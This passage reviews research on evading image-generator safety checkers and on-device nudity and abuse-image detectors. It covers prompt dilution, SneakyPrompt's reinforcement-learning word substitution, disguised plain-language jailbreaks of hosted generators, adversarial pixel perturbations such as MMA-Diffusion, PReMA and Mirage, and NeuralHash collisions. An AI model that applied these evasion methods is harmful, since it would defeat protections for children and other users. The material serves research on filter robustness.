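The developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In the model's documentation, natolambert gave a different reason, "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". The two reasons are compatible, but they need different defences.

Rando and colleagues accepted that sparing users explicit words was a valid aim but thought the disadvantages of secrecy outweighed it. Developers who don't know what a filter covers can't tell what other protection their application needs. Secrecy also allows content to be blocked for other reasons, such as political ones, without anybody noticing. The researchers cited the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should remain secure even if its workings are public.

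The developers' first reason justifies leaving out the exact words, but not the topics they cover. Stating that the filter covers nudity and sexual content but not violence would have offended nobody and answered the researchers' main complaint. The developers could have put the exact words in a separate file with a warning for anyone who needed them.

A comment in the discussion of natolambert's proposed text is direct evidence that the lack of such a sentence misled people. The commenter wanted to be sure that the model would not produce certain things, and asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected "besides nudity". They were assuming that the filter covered more than it did. The maintainers merged the text with its line about hiding the concepts. Hugging Face's *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines*, which apply to the software library containing the checker, commit the project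 to "explaining our choices to users". The project explained that it was hiding the concepts, but users also needed to know what the filter left out.

Secrecy was also a poor defence against reverse engineering, since the attack took a minute of computing. Kerckhoffs' principle doesn't quite fit, however, because it relies on a secret key to protect a cipher whose design is public. A bundled filter has no key, so publishing its workings could in principle help people get round it, though whether it did here is an empirical question.

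Most attackers had little use for the list of words. They could remove the checker without it, or reword a prompt until an image got through, which the researchers also did without the list. An attacker who calculates how to evade the checker uses the stored embeddings and thresholds, which every user already had. For example, *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (2025) describes an attack calculated from those numbers, without the words.

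The list of words probably helps attackers little, because the developers had already published everything else. It might be more useful against a website that keeps its filter on a server. *Mirage* (2026), a study of attacks on output checkers, considers an attacker who sees only whether each picture is accepted or rejected. But if the website uses the Stable Diffusion checker, the attacker can download and study a copy, and if it uses another filter, the list may not apply. The list could still save an attacker some time, though nobody has measured how many have used it.

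Other people found the recovered concepts useful. *nsfw-filter*, by the developer m1guelpf, is a hosted copy of the checker that names the concepts an image has matched, and it has run 8.4 million times. It is adapted from the example code that accompanied the paper, according to Young's *A beginner's guide to the Nsfw-Filter model by M1guelpf on Replicate*. Replicate's *stable diffusion safety checker* page, for another copy on the same hosting service, records only 576 runs. That copy costs about a hundred times as much per image and takes nearly two minutes instead of one second, so price and speed probably explain the difference in use better than the concept names do. A few busy applications could also account for most of the 8.4 million runs.

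Leu and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that nobody had revealed the checker's concepts, but Rando and colleagues had published them in a research paper 20 months earlier. If researchers auditing the checker could miss the paper, so could an application developer with less time to read. The checker's own documentation was the natural place to list the concepts.

### Whether documentation has improved

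When Rando and colleagues examined the checker, it had no model card, the page where developers normally describe a model's purpose, training and limitations. They recommended that developers publish a regularly updated list of each filter's known failures, as software companies do for security flaws, and name someone outsiders can report new failures to.

The checker has since been given a model card, but most of it is empty. *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the research group that shared the model, has "More information needed" under the description, the training data and the evaluation results. It states that the model can identify NSFW images, but not that this means only sexual ones. Its discussion of bias is largely about language models and CLIP in general. The slower of the two hosted copies still displayed this card in July 2026.

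Some other filters have better documentation. Qu and colleagues released one, PerspectiveVision, with definitions of the 11 categories of unsafe image it covers, from sexual content to spam. They published its scores on their own test images and on five outside collections, where its average F1 score was 0.836. An application developer can choose which categories to block and look up how well the filter performs. However, it is a research tool built mainly to improve on existing filters, so its makers had good reason to measure it carefully.

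The page for NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, a tool for cleaning image collections, lists the filter's architecture, source and score range. Neither this filter nor PerspectiveVision ships with an image generator, so they are weak evidence about the filters that do.

Technical details like these also leave out much of what an application developer needs. NVIDIA's filter is based on a LAION detector, apparently the same one that Leu and colleagues audited alongside the Stable Diffusion checker. LAION trained it on about 242,000 images but did not say how it chose them. In the collection of captioned web images, that detector wrongly flagged 18.5% of the photographs of women and 0.7% of the photographs of men.

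## Controlled experiments: evading an image filter that is still running

Deleting the Stable Diffusion checker is easier than evading it, so evasion matters mainly when the attacker can't modify the program, such as on a website's server or in an app on a locked phone. If that program uses the public checker, the attacker can practise on a downloaded copy and submit only the finished attack.

Researchers who study evasion therefore leave the filter running and change only the user's input, either the wording of a prompt or, on services that accept pictures, the pixels of an uploaded picture.

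### Prompt dilution

Rando and colleagues got explicit pictures past the checker by adding details unrelated to nudity to their prompts, a method they call prompt dilution. One diluted prompt produced explicit pictures that passed about half the time.

Dilution works because the checker computes a single embedding for the whole picture. Suppose, as a simplification, that this embedding points in the direction of a + b, where a is the embedding of an explicit half of the picture and b that of a harmless half, both of length 1. The similarity to a blocked concept c is then

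cos(a + b, c) = (cos(a, c) + cos(b, c)) / ‖a + b‖

If the explicit half scores 0.24 by itself, the harmless half scores 0.08, and the two halves have a similarity of 0.6, then ‖a + b‖ is about 1.79 and the whole picture scores about 0.18. A threshold of 0.19 would block the explicit half alone but not the whole picture, although a viewer sees the explicit half just as clearly in both.

Rando and colleagues suggested cutting each picture into parts and checking them separately, or fine-tuning CLIP so that explicit content counts for more. They also noted that a prompt filter would make this kind of rewording harder. Checking parts would probably increase false alarms. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless parts, with independent errors, would flag nearly 10% of harmless pictures cut into ten parts.

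The figure of one half comes from one prompt. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, re-ran the published examples and reported lower success rates of 33.3% when they tried each prompt once and 23.51% when they repeated them. They acknowledged that there were very few examples. The 2022 paper lists three sexual prompts, so 33.3% may be a single success. Dilution works some of the time, but nobody has measured how often on a large set of prompts.

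*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a more recent attack that automates a similar trick. A program prompts the generator to include a harmless visual cue, such as a logo, and finds by trial and error which cues make an image filter less likely to block the result.

### Searching for a prompt automatically

SneakyPrompt is a program that looks for prompts a filter will accept. Many different prompts produce much the same picture, and the requests a filter blocks don't exactly match the pictures it is meant to prevent. A few of the prompts that would produce a particular forbidden picture are therefore likely to be allowed. The difficulty is finding one without making thousands of attempts.

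The program takes a blocked prompt, identifies the words most likely to have caused the block, and replaces them with invented strings made of word fragments. A text encoder splits words into fragments, so a string that means nothing to a person can still have an embedding close to that of the original word. The program then submits the new prompt and checks whether it returns an image.

The program receives a penalty for a blocked prompt and a reward for an accepted one, with larger rewards for pictures that better match the original request. It then favours fragments that have earned rewards, a method called reinforcement learning.

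Yang, Hui and colleagues tested it with 200 prompts written by ChatGPT. Against the Stable Diffusion checker it succeeded every time, after an average of 9.5 submissions. An undirected search also succeeded every time but needed 1,094. A website might well overlook ten requests from one account but would easily notice a thousand.

The checker was easy to evade because its scores were close to the cut-off of 0.5. Pictures from the original prompts averaged 0.546, and pictures from the replacement prompts averaged 0.441. On a classifier that reads text, the original prompts averaged 0.976. Against that classifier, the program needed about 20 submissions and still failed for roughly a fifth of the prompts.

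A prompt that evades an image filter once may not do so again, because each run produces a different picture, which may score too high. When the researchers re-used their successful prompts with new starting noise, the success rate against the Stable Diffusion checker fell to 69%. Filters that read only the prompt produced the same result each time, so re-used prompts always passed. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024), which automates the attack with language models, reports the same pattern, with re-used prompts passing image-based filters about half the time. Someone who copies such a prompt from a forum and gets a black image can run it again.

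A local copy gave this attack little advantage. SneakyPrompt uses a text encoder on the attacker's own machine, and the researchers compared the target's exact encoder with a different one. Both gave a 100% success rate and needed about the same number of submissions. The exact encoder's only advantage was that the pictures matched somewhat better. The program also succeeded 57% of the time against DALL·E 2, OpenAI's hosted image generator, whose filter outsiders could not download.

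SneakyPrompt's invented words are a weakness, since a prompt filter could reject strings that appear in no dictionary. *Mirage* used a language model to score how improbable the prompts were, and the score more than doubled after SneakyPrompt altered them. But this defence fails if the attacker can get the same result with ordinary words.

### Rewording in plain language

Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, tested whether ordinary words are enough. They wrote prompts by hand in fluent English, using five kinds of disguise:

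- presenting the request as a version of a famous artwork
- burying it in a long description of fashion or lifestyle
- making it look like educational material
- asking for a figure made of some material instead of a person
- placing a threatening act in a harmless story

They tried each disguise 150 times on each of Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. Success rates ranged from 49% to 74%. Changing the material worked best on all four, at 69% to 74%, and the lifestyle descriptions did worst on three.

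These results are good evidence that hosted systems often accept a politely disguised request, but weaker evidence about harm. A marble nude is a normal subject in sculpture, and a company may have decided to allow it. Whether such a picture counts as a successful attack depends on each company's rules, and Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements may not match them.

Four of the 20 percentages would also require half a success. For example, 62.33% of 150 is 93.5. Averaging two judges' verdicts would produce such figures, but the paper doesn't mention doing this.

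The study's Stable Diffusion results are harder to use. The model is version 1.4 in the text but version 1.5 in the results table. For four of the five disguises, the printed average is 3 to 10 percentage points below the actual average of the three columns it summarises. The success rate of up to 74.47% given in the abstract is the highest single entry, for one disguise and one checker, and it counts a prompt as successful if any of four pictures succeeded.

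It is also unclear whether the checkers were the filters being evaded or the judges of success. The study defines a successful picture as one that passes the safety checks and shows restricted content, but the researchers say they followed earlier work that used the checkers as judges and counted a flagged picture as a success. The 73.55% reported for the Stable Diffusion checker under the best disguise could therefore be the share of prompts for which it missed restricted content or the share for which it detected it.

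### Altering an uploaded picture

Image-editing services give an attacker a second input to manipulate, because the user supplies a picture as well as a prompt. The server edits the picture and runs the checker on the result. The attacker can't change the result directly, but can add an adversarial perturbation to the picture before uploading it.

A white-box attacker calculates this change on a local copy of the whole system. Write sᵢ for the edited picture's similarity to blocked concept i, and tᵢ for that concept's threshold. The attacker wants to reduce

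excess = Σ max(sᵢ − tᵢ, 0)

to zero. A concept below its threshold contributes nothing to this sum, so the calculation deals only with the concepts that would cause a block. When the excess is zero, the checker passes the picture.

Every step from the uploaded pixels to the similarity scores is arithmetic, including the steps inside the generator. The attacker can therefore calculate which small changes to the upload would lower the excess, make them, and repeat. The calculation uses the embeddings and thresholds that ship with every copy of Stable Diffusion.

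Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *MMA-Diffusion*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5. To avoid using real victims, they took pictures of invented people from the gallery of Midjourney, a hosted image generator. They first confirmed that the checker blocked the explicit edits, then altered about 60 pictures and asked six people to judge the results. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed the checker and the judges found explicit content. Attempts succeeded 79% of the time for single pictures and 89% when the attacker could take the best of four.

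In the *MMA-Diffusion* experiment by Yang, Gao and colleagues, the checker was running and most of the altered pictures passed it. *Mirage* correctly states in its text that the attack can get past a checker if the attacker has the weights, but wrongly states in a note to its comparison table that the image version does not.

The attack was much less effective on image checkers it had not been calculated for. When Yang, Gao and colleagues tried the same pictures on two other checkers, the best-of-four success rates were 31% and 20%. A website that uses the public checker unchanged is therefore much more exposed to this attack than one that uses a different checker, even one that is no more accurate on ordinary pictures.

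Some apps reduce the user's control further by fixing the prompt, such as an app that only changes the colour of clothes in an uploaded photo. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, from October 2025, describes PReMA, an attack on such apps. It alters the uploaded picture so that the generator produces something close to a picture the attacker has chosen, despite the harmless prompt.

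PReMA can pursue this aim alone or also reduce the excess defined above. The researchers compared the two versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its checker running, and six people judged the results:

| Content the attacker wanted | Without the checker calculation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 12% | 74% |
| Disturbing | 42% | 88% |

Each percentage is the share of all generated pictures that both passed the checker and showed the content. The rise from 12% to 74% is the clearest measurement of how much the checker's weights help an attacker, because the researchers changed nothing else. The checker stopped a surprising number of disturbing pictures, given that none of its concepts covers violence. Some of those pictures may also have contained nudity.

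PReMA needs the generator's weights too, and it often fails on a different generator. Pictures prepared on one version of the Kandinsky image generator rarely produced sexual content on Stable Diffusion. The researchers call this the main limit on real-world use. An app that runs a public model is the most exposed, because anyone can download the same model and prepare the picture on it.

### Mirage

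*Mirage*, from October 2026, describes an attack that does not require the checker's weights. The attacker sees only whether each request returns a picture or a black image. The targets were Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor Stable Diffusion XL, and Kandinsky 2.2, all set up to accept a picture as part of the request. An encoder turns the uploaded picture into an embedding, which guides the generator.

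The attacker chooses a target, either an explicit picture or a written description, and an ordinary picture to hide it in. The program uses public CLIP models as surrogates and makes changes to the ordinary picture, too small for a person to see, that move its embedding towards the target's. It also pushes the embedding away from the concepts that Rando and colleagues recovered in 2022.

These two aims conflict because an explicit target is close to words for nudity. The program looks for a compromise that still resembles the target but is less similar to the general concepts. The researchers expected the compromise to work on checkers they had not studied, because well-trained models tend to arrange meanings in similar ways.

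If the filter still blocks the picture, the program makes small random changes and submits it again, up to 20 times. *Mirage* reports results with and without each part of the method. The table gives bypass rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 100 written targets and 200 picture targets. NudeNet looks for particular exposed body parts, and the third checker is a vision transformer, a type of neural network, trained to classify whole images as safe or unsafe.

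| Target | Method | Stable Diffusion checker | NudeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Match the target only | 43% | 14% | 20% |
| Text | Also avoid the 2022 concepts | 63% | 39% | 40% |
| Text | Also resubmit | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Picture | Match the target only | 4.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Picture | Also avoid the 2022 concepts | 7.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Picture | Also resubmit | 80% | 43.5% | 18.5% |

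With picture targets, most of the success came from resubmission, which raised the bypass rate against the Stable Diffusion checker from 7.5% to 80%. Avoiding the concepts still mattered, because an earlier attack that only matches the target passed the same checker just 54.5% of the time with resubmission added.

Reverse engineering the checker left open how much the recovered list helps an attacker, and the text results also help answer this. Avoiding the listed concepts raised the bypass rate by 20 percentage points on the Stable Diffusion checker, 25 on NudeNet and 20 on the vision transformer. Only the Stable Diffusion checker uses the list, yet it was no more vulnerable to this step than the others. Avoiding a guessed list of ordinary words for nudity might have worked about as well, but the researchers did not test this.

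Written targets were probably easier for several reasons. They came from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, including violence and other themes besides sex. The Stable Diffusion checker was not designed to catch those other themes, which may partly explain the 100% success rate against it. A written description also leaves the generator more freedom than a particular picture does, and some of the results may have been mild.

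The order of the checkers in the table doesn't hold for every generator. On Stable Diffusion XL, with picture targets, NudeNet let through 98% and the vision transformer 28%. On Kandinsky 2.2, all three checkers let everything through, but its pictures matched the targets less well, so they may have been less explicit and more likely to get past a checker.

### Getting past the filter and getting the picture

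A picture that passes the filter but has lost the forbidden content counts toward the bypass rate but not the attack success rate. When *Mirage* tested SneakyPrompt against the Stable Diffusion checker, 85% of attempts passed, but only 39% both passed and matched the request. Against NudeNet, the figures were 83% and 26%. Replacing the words that triggered the filter had often removed the meaning as well.

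*Mirage*'s own attack on the Stable Diffusion checker with written targets had a bypass rate of 100% and an attack success rate of 84%, which are 15 and 45 percentage points higher than SneakyPrompt's. Attack success rate is the fairer comparison because an attacker has no use for a picture of the wrong thing.

*MMA-Diffusion* reports the two steps separately for a different attack, which rewrites prompts and was tested on hosted services in 2023. Midjourney accepted 22% of the rewritten prompts for adult content, and 18% of those accepted produced it, so the overall success rate was about 4%. It accepted every prompt meant to depict a well-known person, but fewer than half produced the right person. Because the attack avoids the person's name, a request for Joe Biden often produced Barack Obama.

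Researchers do not use the names of these measures consistently. In *SneakyPrompt*, the "bypass rate" also requires the picture to match the request, which makes it an attack success rate. In *SafeGuider*, the "attack success rate" against a filter is the share of prompts that get through, which is a bypass rate. Elsewhere in the PReMA paper, an attack succeeds when the checker flags the picture, because the researchers were using the checker there to determine whether the picture was explicit.

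Definitions and set-ups together explain why results for the same attack on the same checker range from 35.5% to 100%:

| Source of the SneakyPrompt result | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Hui and colleagues, new prompts | Passed and matched the request | 100% |
| Yang, Hui and colleagues, re-used prompts | Passed and matched the request | 69% |
| *Mirage* | Passed | 85% |
| *Mirage* | Passed and matched the request | 39% |
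| Mustafa and colleagues | At least one success in four pictures, with the checker's role unclear | 45% |
| *SafeGuider* | Passed | 35.5% |

*Mirage* allowed SneakyPrompt to change at most four words and took its prompts from I2P, whereas Yang, Hui and colleagues used prompts written by ChatGPT. *SafeGuider* tested a ready-made set of prompts rather than searching for new ones. Researchers also tend to tune their own attack more carefully than the older ones they compare it with. None of these figures is wrong, but any one of them alone would give a poor idea of how well the checker resists this attack.

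*SafeGuider* is useful because it tests a new prompt filter rather than promoting an attack, and it measures the Stable Diffusion checker for comparison. The checker let through between 7% and 64.5% of the prompts in six collections of sexual prompts, and blocked 2.3% and 0.6% of the prompts in two harmless collections.

The upper figure probably overstates the checker's failures. *SafeGuider* counted a miss whenever a prompt labelled unsafe produced a picture that passed, even if the picture was harmless and the checker was right to pass it. The lowest figure, 7%, came from prompts designed to push a sexual concept strongly into the generator. Such prompts are likely to produce very explicit pictures, which an output checker can easily recognise.

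The results for violence and other themes are less trustworthy. In one collection of such prompts, the checker supposedly let through only 21%, although none of its concepts covers this material. According to a second table in the same paper, it removed only 16% of the harmful content in that collection, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure.

### Judging the evidence

Most of these experiments used old generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 date from 2022, and Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 2.2 from 2023. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, published in September 2026, still includes version 1.4 among its targets. These models remain useful to researchers because the weights are free and new results can be compared with earlier ones. Some websites also still use the old checker, so the results apply directly to them. But none of these studies tested the filters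 that Black Forest Labs supplies with its FLUX models, and the failure rates they report may not apply to newer filters.

The researchers usually attached the checkers themselves. *Mirage* placed the vision transformer and NudeNet, both separate downloads, after each generator. A company might add a prompt filter, keep its choice of checker secret, or have staff review accounts with many refusals. The hosted systems in *MMA-Diffusion* and in the study by Mustafa and colleagues are closer to real conditions, but outsiders can't tell which part of such a system let a picture through.

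Automatic scoring affects *Mirage* most. *Mirage* counts a picture as successful if it passes the checker and its CLIP similarity to the target is above a set level. CLIP similarity measures whether two things have related meanings, not whether a picture is explicit, so a clothed person in the right pose and setting could score quite well. The attack also works by raising similarity in CLIP models, so scoring it with CLIP may overstate its success.

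For picture targets, the scoring rule excluded almost nothing. Against the Stable Diffusion checker, the bypass rate was 80% and the attack success rate was 79.5%. The researchers had set the required similarity at the lower end of what the generator achieved without the checker, so nearly any picture that resembled the target at all would qualify. *MMA-Diffusion* and the PReMA experiment with the checker running are more convincing on this point because people looked at the pictures.

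Those human-judged studies were small. With about 60 pictures, the 79% in *MMA-Diffusion* could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low by chance. *Mirage* used 200 picture targets, enough to rank its three checkers on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Allowing for chance, the plausible ranges are about 74% to 85% for the Stable Diffusion checker, 37% to 50% for NudeNet and 14% to 24% for the vision transformer. But the researchers hid these targets in only a few ordinary pictures, and choosing different ones might have changed all three figures.

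A low bypass rate doesn't prove that a filter is good, because a filter that blocked everything would have a bypass rate of zero. GuardT2I, a prompt filter in the *SafeGuider* comparison, let through at most 26% of the prompts in each sexual collection, but blocked 73% of one harmless collection and 48% of the other. *Mirage* doesn't report how many harmless pictures its three checkers block, so the vision transformer may be hard to fool or may just be strict. A developer choosing between the three would need to test them on harmless pictures.

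Limiting resubmission would help a website more with some generators than with others. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its own checker, an attacker with a picture target would usually fail if allowed one attempt and usually succeed if allowed 20. With Stable Diffusion XL or Kandinsky 2.2 behind the same checker, a limit would hardly help, because every picture target in *Mirage* got through and a success took little more than one attempt on average. A website can limit attempts per account, but an attacker can open more accounts. An app that runs entirely on the user's phone has no server to count attempts. It could count them on the phone, but an attacker who has several phones or can reset the app could keep trying.

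## Case studies of nudity and abuse-image detectors on phones

Apple and Google build nudity detectors into their phones' operating systems. Unlike the checker supplied with an image generator, which scans only that generator's pictures, these detectors scan pictures from any source, including a camera, a stranger or a generative model. They can be used to protect the phone's owner, to restrict what a child sees and sends, or to report the owner to someone else, and different people have a reason to defeat them in each case.

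### Who would want to defeat the detector

Apple's Communication Safety, which is on by default for users under 18, blurs photos and videos that seem to show nudity when a child receives them or is about to send them. It works in Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime and several other places. In iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system, it also checks for gore and violence. Adults can turn on a similar feature called Sensitive Content Warning. Other developers can use the detector through Apple's *Sensitive Content Analysis* framework, which flags sensitive pictures so that an app can hide them until the user decides what to do.

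Google's equivalent is a warning in its Messages app. According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, the warnings are on for children whose parents supervise their accounts, and the children can't turn them off. They are also on by default for other signed-in teenagers, who can turn them off. They are off by default for adults, who can turn them on.

If the parents have set a passcode on an Apple device, a child under 13 can't view a blurred picture until an adult enters the passcode. Google's version shows a supervised child a warning and links to help, but then lets the child view or send the picture.

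| What the detector does | Example | Who has a motive to defeat it | What that person controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the user | An adult turns on nudity warnings | Someone who sends unwanted nude pictures | The picture |
| Restricts the user | A child's phone blurs nude pictures | The child | The phone, within limits the parents set |
| Reports the user | Apple's abandoned 2021 plan for iCloud | Someone who keeps illegal pictures | The phone and the pictures |
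| Reports the user | The same plan | Someone who wants an innocent person reported | Pictures they send to that person |

A child who wants to see a picture can borrow another phone or use an app that doesn't run the check, which is far easier than altering pixels. Building the detector into the operating system prevents some of these workarounds. *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes code in a test version of Android that would add the nudity check to the Photo Picker, the screen many apps use for choosing a picture to share. Siddiqui notes that the check would still miss anything a user sent without using that screen.

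Apple originally planned to notify parents when a child under 13 chose to view a blurred picture. According to iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27*, it dropped this plan before launch because of concerns about how abusive caregivers might respond. In 2024 it introduced the passcode requirement instead. TidBITS's *communication safety requires a screen time password in latest systems* (2024) points out that a child now has to give up or talk to an adult. A child may also learn the passcode, and Apple (2026) offers to notify parents when somebody enters it on the child's device.

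None of these features reports anyone automatically. Someone who receives a nude picture in an Apple message can report the sender to Apple, which reviews the picture and may pass it to the police.

### The attack on SafetyCore

Google Messages uses the SafetyCore component to classify pictures. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* put SafetyCore's installations at over a billion and described complaints from Android users who, in early 2025, found it on their phones without warning. According to The Hacker News' *Google Confirms Android SafetyCore Enables AI-Powered On-Device Content Classification* (2025), Google responded that SafetyCore does no client-side scanning.

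Android System SafetyCore does client-side scanning by the usual definition, at least once the warnings are on, because it checks content on the user's own device. Google's claim that it does not makes more sense if the term means searching a phone and reporting what is there. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* states that the component classifies a picture only when an app requests it and sends neither the picture nor the result to Google.

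In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) carried out a white-box attack on the classifier. All three work for Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for AI models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that unprotected models are at risk.

The classifier on a Google Pixel 6 was stored as an ordinary, unencrypted file. Most phone software is shipped as compiled machine instructions, which take some effort to interpret. A neural network is usually shipped as a data file that lists its layers and weights, which a separate program called an inference engine reads to run the network. Only a few inference engines are widely used, and most are open source, so people who know their file formats can recognise a model quickly.

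The researchers worked out what the model did by examining its structure and feeding it pictures. It takes a small colour image and returns four scores. Explicit pictures pushed some of the scores above 0.5, but harmless pictures did not.

Next, the researchers converted the model to a form that let them compute gradients, which show how each pixel affects the score and were also used in the attacks on image generators' checkers. With the gradients, they could alter an explicit picture so that SafetyCore wouldn't blur it, or a harmless picture so that it would.

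The researchers' only published evidence for these results is a Google Messages screenshot in which three slightly altered harmless pictures are blurred. For ethical reasons, they did not show an explicit picture getting through. They use the same method in both directions, so there is little reason to doubt that it can also let explicit pictures through, but they give no success rate for either direction.

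Three pictures are not enough to establish the researchers' further conclusion that an attacker could bypass the filter completely, "regardless of the input", because all Android devices share the same model. The researchers prepared the pictures at the small size the model accepts and avoided ordinary photo compression, which would have removed part of the perturbation. They did not measure how often the attack works on full-size photographs after a messaging service has compressed them. Google can also replace the model, and the researchers accept that pictures prepared for one version may not work on the next.

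The attack would best suit a stranger sending an unwanted picture, who could prepare it in advance so that it arrives unblurred. It adds little to the risk from outgoing pictures, because a teenager under pressure to send one could simply dismiss Google's warning instead of processing the picture with special software first.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the kind of pictures the model had learned from, but failed, perhaps because the training pictures were so varied. One failed attempt doesn't prove that the training pictures are safe, but it is mildly reassuring for anyone who appears in them.

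### Why quantization and encryption did not help

Google had quantized the SafetyCore model, which means storing each weight as a small whole number instead of a long decimal. Quantization makes a model smaller and faster. It also gets in the way of a gradient attack, because rounding hides the effect of very small changes. The usual method turns a weight w into a whole number q, and the same two constants turn it back into an approximate weight w′:

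q = round(w / s + z)

w′ = s × (q − z)

Here s is the step size and z is an offset. If s is 0.02, z is 10 and the original weight w is 0.533, then w / s + z is 36.65, which rounds to 37. Reversing the calculation gives 0.54, an error of 0.007. Rounding can never cause an error of more than half a step, which is 0.01 in this example.

The phone needs s and z to run the model, so both come with it. Guyomard and colleagues used them to restore the weights and found no significant difference between the restored model and the original. Pictures they prepared on the restored model also fooled the original.

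Encrypting the file would have made it harder to find, but a phone has to decrypt a model before running it, and someone with full control of the phone can copy the decrypted version from memory. A model that an app downloads each time and never stores can be copied the same way. These measures would still stop a casual attacker who only searches the phone's files, and they would have stopped this study at its first step.

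A developer can also make the classifier itself harder to fool through adversarial training, which adds altered pictures to the training data. This often makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Guyomard and colleagues consider adversarial training a partial defence because an attacker can keep generating new variants.

The paper records no response from Google, and Google's help pages for SafetyCore don't mention the attack. The pages refer to public logs that Google says verify its claims about the software. The logs may reassure owners who suspect SafetyCore of spying, but they don't make the model harder to copy. Google has since listed videos as well as images among the things the detector checks, and the Photo Picker code suggests that more apps will use it.

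### Apple's plan to look for known abuse images

In August 2021, Apple announced a detector that would check pictures being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service, against a list of known child sexual abuse images. Child protection organisations would supply the list as perceptual hashes, and users' devices would store it only in encrypted form. Once a user had a set number of matches, Apple could decrypt the matching pictures, and its staff would review them before reporting the user.

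Apple's hash was called NeuralHash. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works. A neural network turns a picture into a list z of 128 numbers. The system then computes 96 different weighted sums of those numbers and records only whether each sum is positive. If bᵢ is the list of weights for sum number i, then

bit i = 1 if bᵢ · z > 0, and 0 otherwise

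The resulting 96 bits are the hash. A resized copy of a picture should produce nearly the same z, so the sums should keep their signs and the hash should stay the same. Two pictures match only if all 96 bits agree.

AppleInsider reported in *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* that a Reddit user had found a version of NeuralHash already on people's phones in iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it as a working program. The reverse engineering took barely two weeks, as Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) note in *Bugs in our Pockets*, in which 14 security researchers critique client-side scanning.

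Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had produced several second-preimage collisions. A collision is a pair of different pictures with the same hash. In a second-preimage collision, the attacker starts with a given picture and has to make another that matches it, which is usually harder than finding any matching pair. An attacker who can do this could make a harmless picture that matches an entry on the list and send it to someone they want to get into trouble.

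Apple replied that the version in iOS 14.3 was not the one it planned to release. This is plausible, because the extracted version failed to recognise pictures after some simple edits that Apple had said the finished system would handle. But the finished version would also have been on users' devices, where somebody could have extracted it the same way.

Apple's plan had better defences against false accusations. An attacker would have needed to get several pictures into the victim's photo library, and Apple's staff would have looked at them before reporting anyone. AppleInsider called the attack theoretical at best, though one of its readers pointed out that some messaging apps save pictures to the library automatically.

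Apple also said it would check matches with further hashes on its servers. An attacker who couldn't study those hashes would find it harder to fool both checks, although Abelson and colleagues cite evidence that changes which fool one perceptual hash often fool others. A picture that didn't match on the phone would never reach the extra hashes or the human reviewers, so neither would help against evasion.

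### Forcing a match and avoiding one

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and tested both kinds of attack on 10,000 ordinary photographs. In place of the real list, they used the hashes of 20,580 pictures of dogs. For each photograph, they chose the dog picture with the most similar hash, then adjusted the photograph until all 96 bits of the two hashes matched. This worked for 91% of the photographs. Some of the altered photographs had conspicuous patches of colour, but many looked almost unchanged.

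Avoiding a match worked every time and was much easier than forcing one. To force a match, an attacker has to get the signs of all 96 sums right, but changing any one sign is enough to avoid it. With so many sums, at least one is likely to be so close to zero that a small change flips its sign. Avoiding a match took about five rounds of adjustment on average, compared with about 1,190 for forcing one.

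Apple wouldn't have solved the problem by treating hashes that differed in a few bits as matches, because Struppek and colleagues were able to change at least half of the bits in every picture's hash with little visible loss of quality.

People without the model's weights could evade NeuralHash too. Struppek and colleagues tried common photo-editor changes on about 1.3 million pictures. Depending on the edit, the share of hash bits that changed ranged from almost none to more than a third. In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) altered pictures using only the hashes that the system returned. They changed the hash in all 10,000 of their tests, and the pictures usually looked nearly the same.

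To test whether a hash reveals anything about its picture, Struppek and colleagues also trained a program to guess from the hash alone which of 1,000 categories the picture belonged to. It was right 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. One hash therefore reveals very little, but someone with the hashes of a person's whole photo library might learn roughly what was in it. Abelson and colleagues cite a more worrying result for PhotoDNA, a hash from Microsoft. A researcher turned PhotoDNA hashes back into tiny thumbnails, some clear enough to identify a person. Storing a list of such hashes on every phone could therefore expose the victims in the original images.

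In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye found the same weakness in five other perceptual hashing algorithms, including Facebook's PDQ. Their attacker could compute the hash of any picture but didn't know how the algorithm worked. The attack altered more than 99.9% of the images enough to escape detection while preserving their content.

These systems allow some difference between hashes. A picture X matches a listed picture Y if

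distance(h(X), h(Y)) ≤ T

where h is the hash and T is the greatest difference allowed. Raising T would catch more altered copies, but it would also match more unrelated pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated that a T high enough to make their attack harder would probably mean flagging more than a billion images a day. Adding altered pictures to the list wouldn't help much either, because the attack can produce a different alteration each time.

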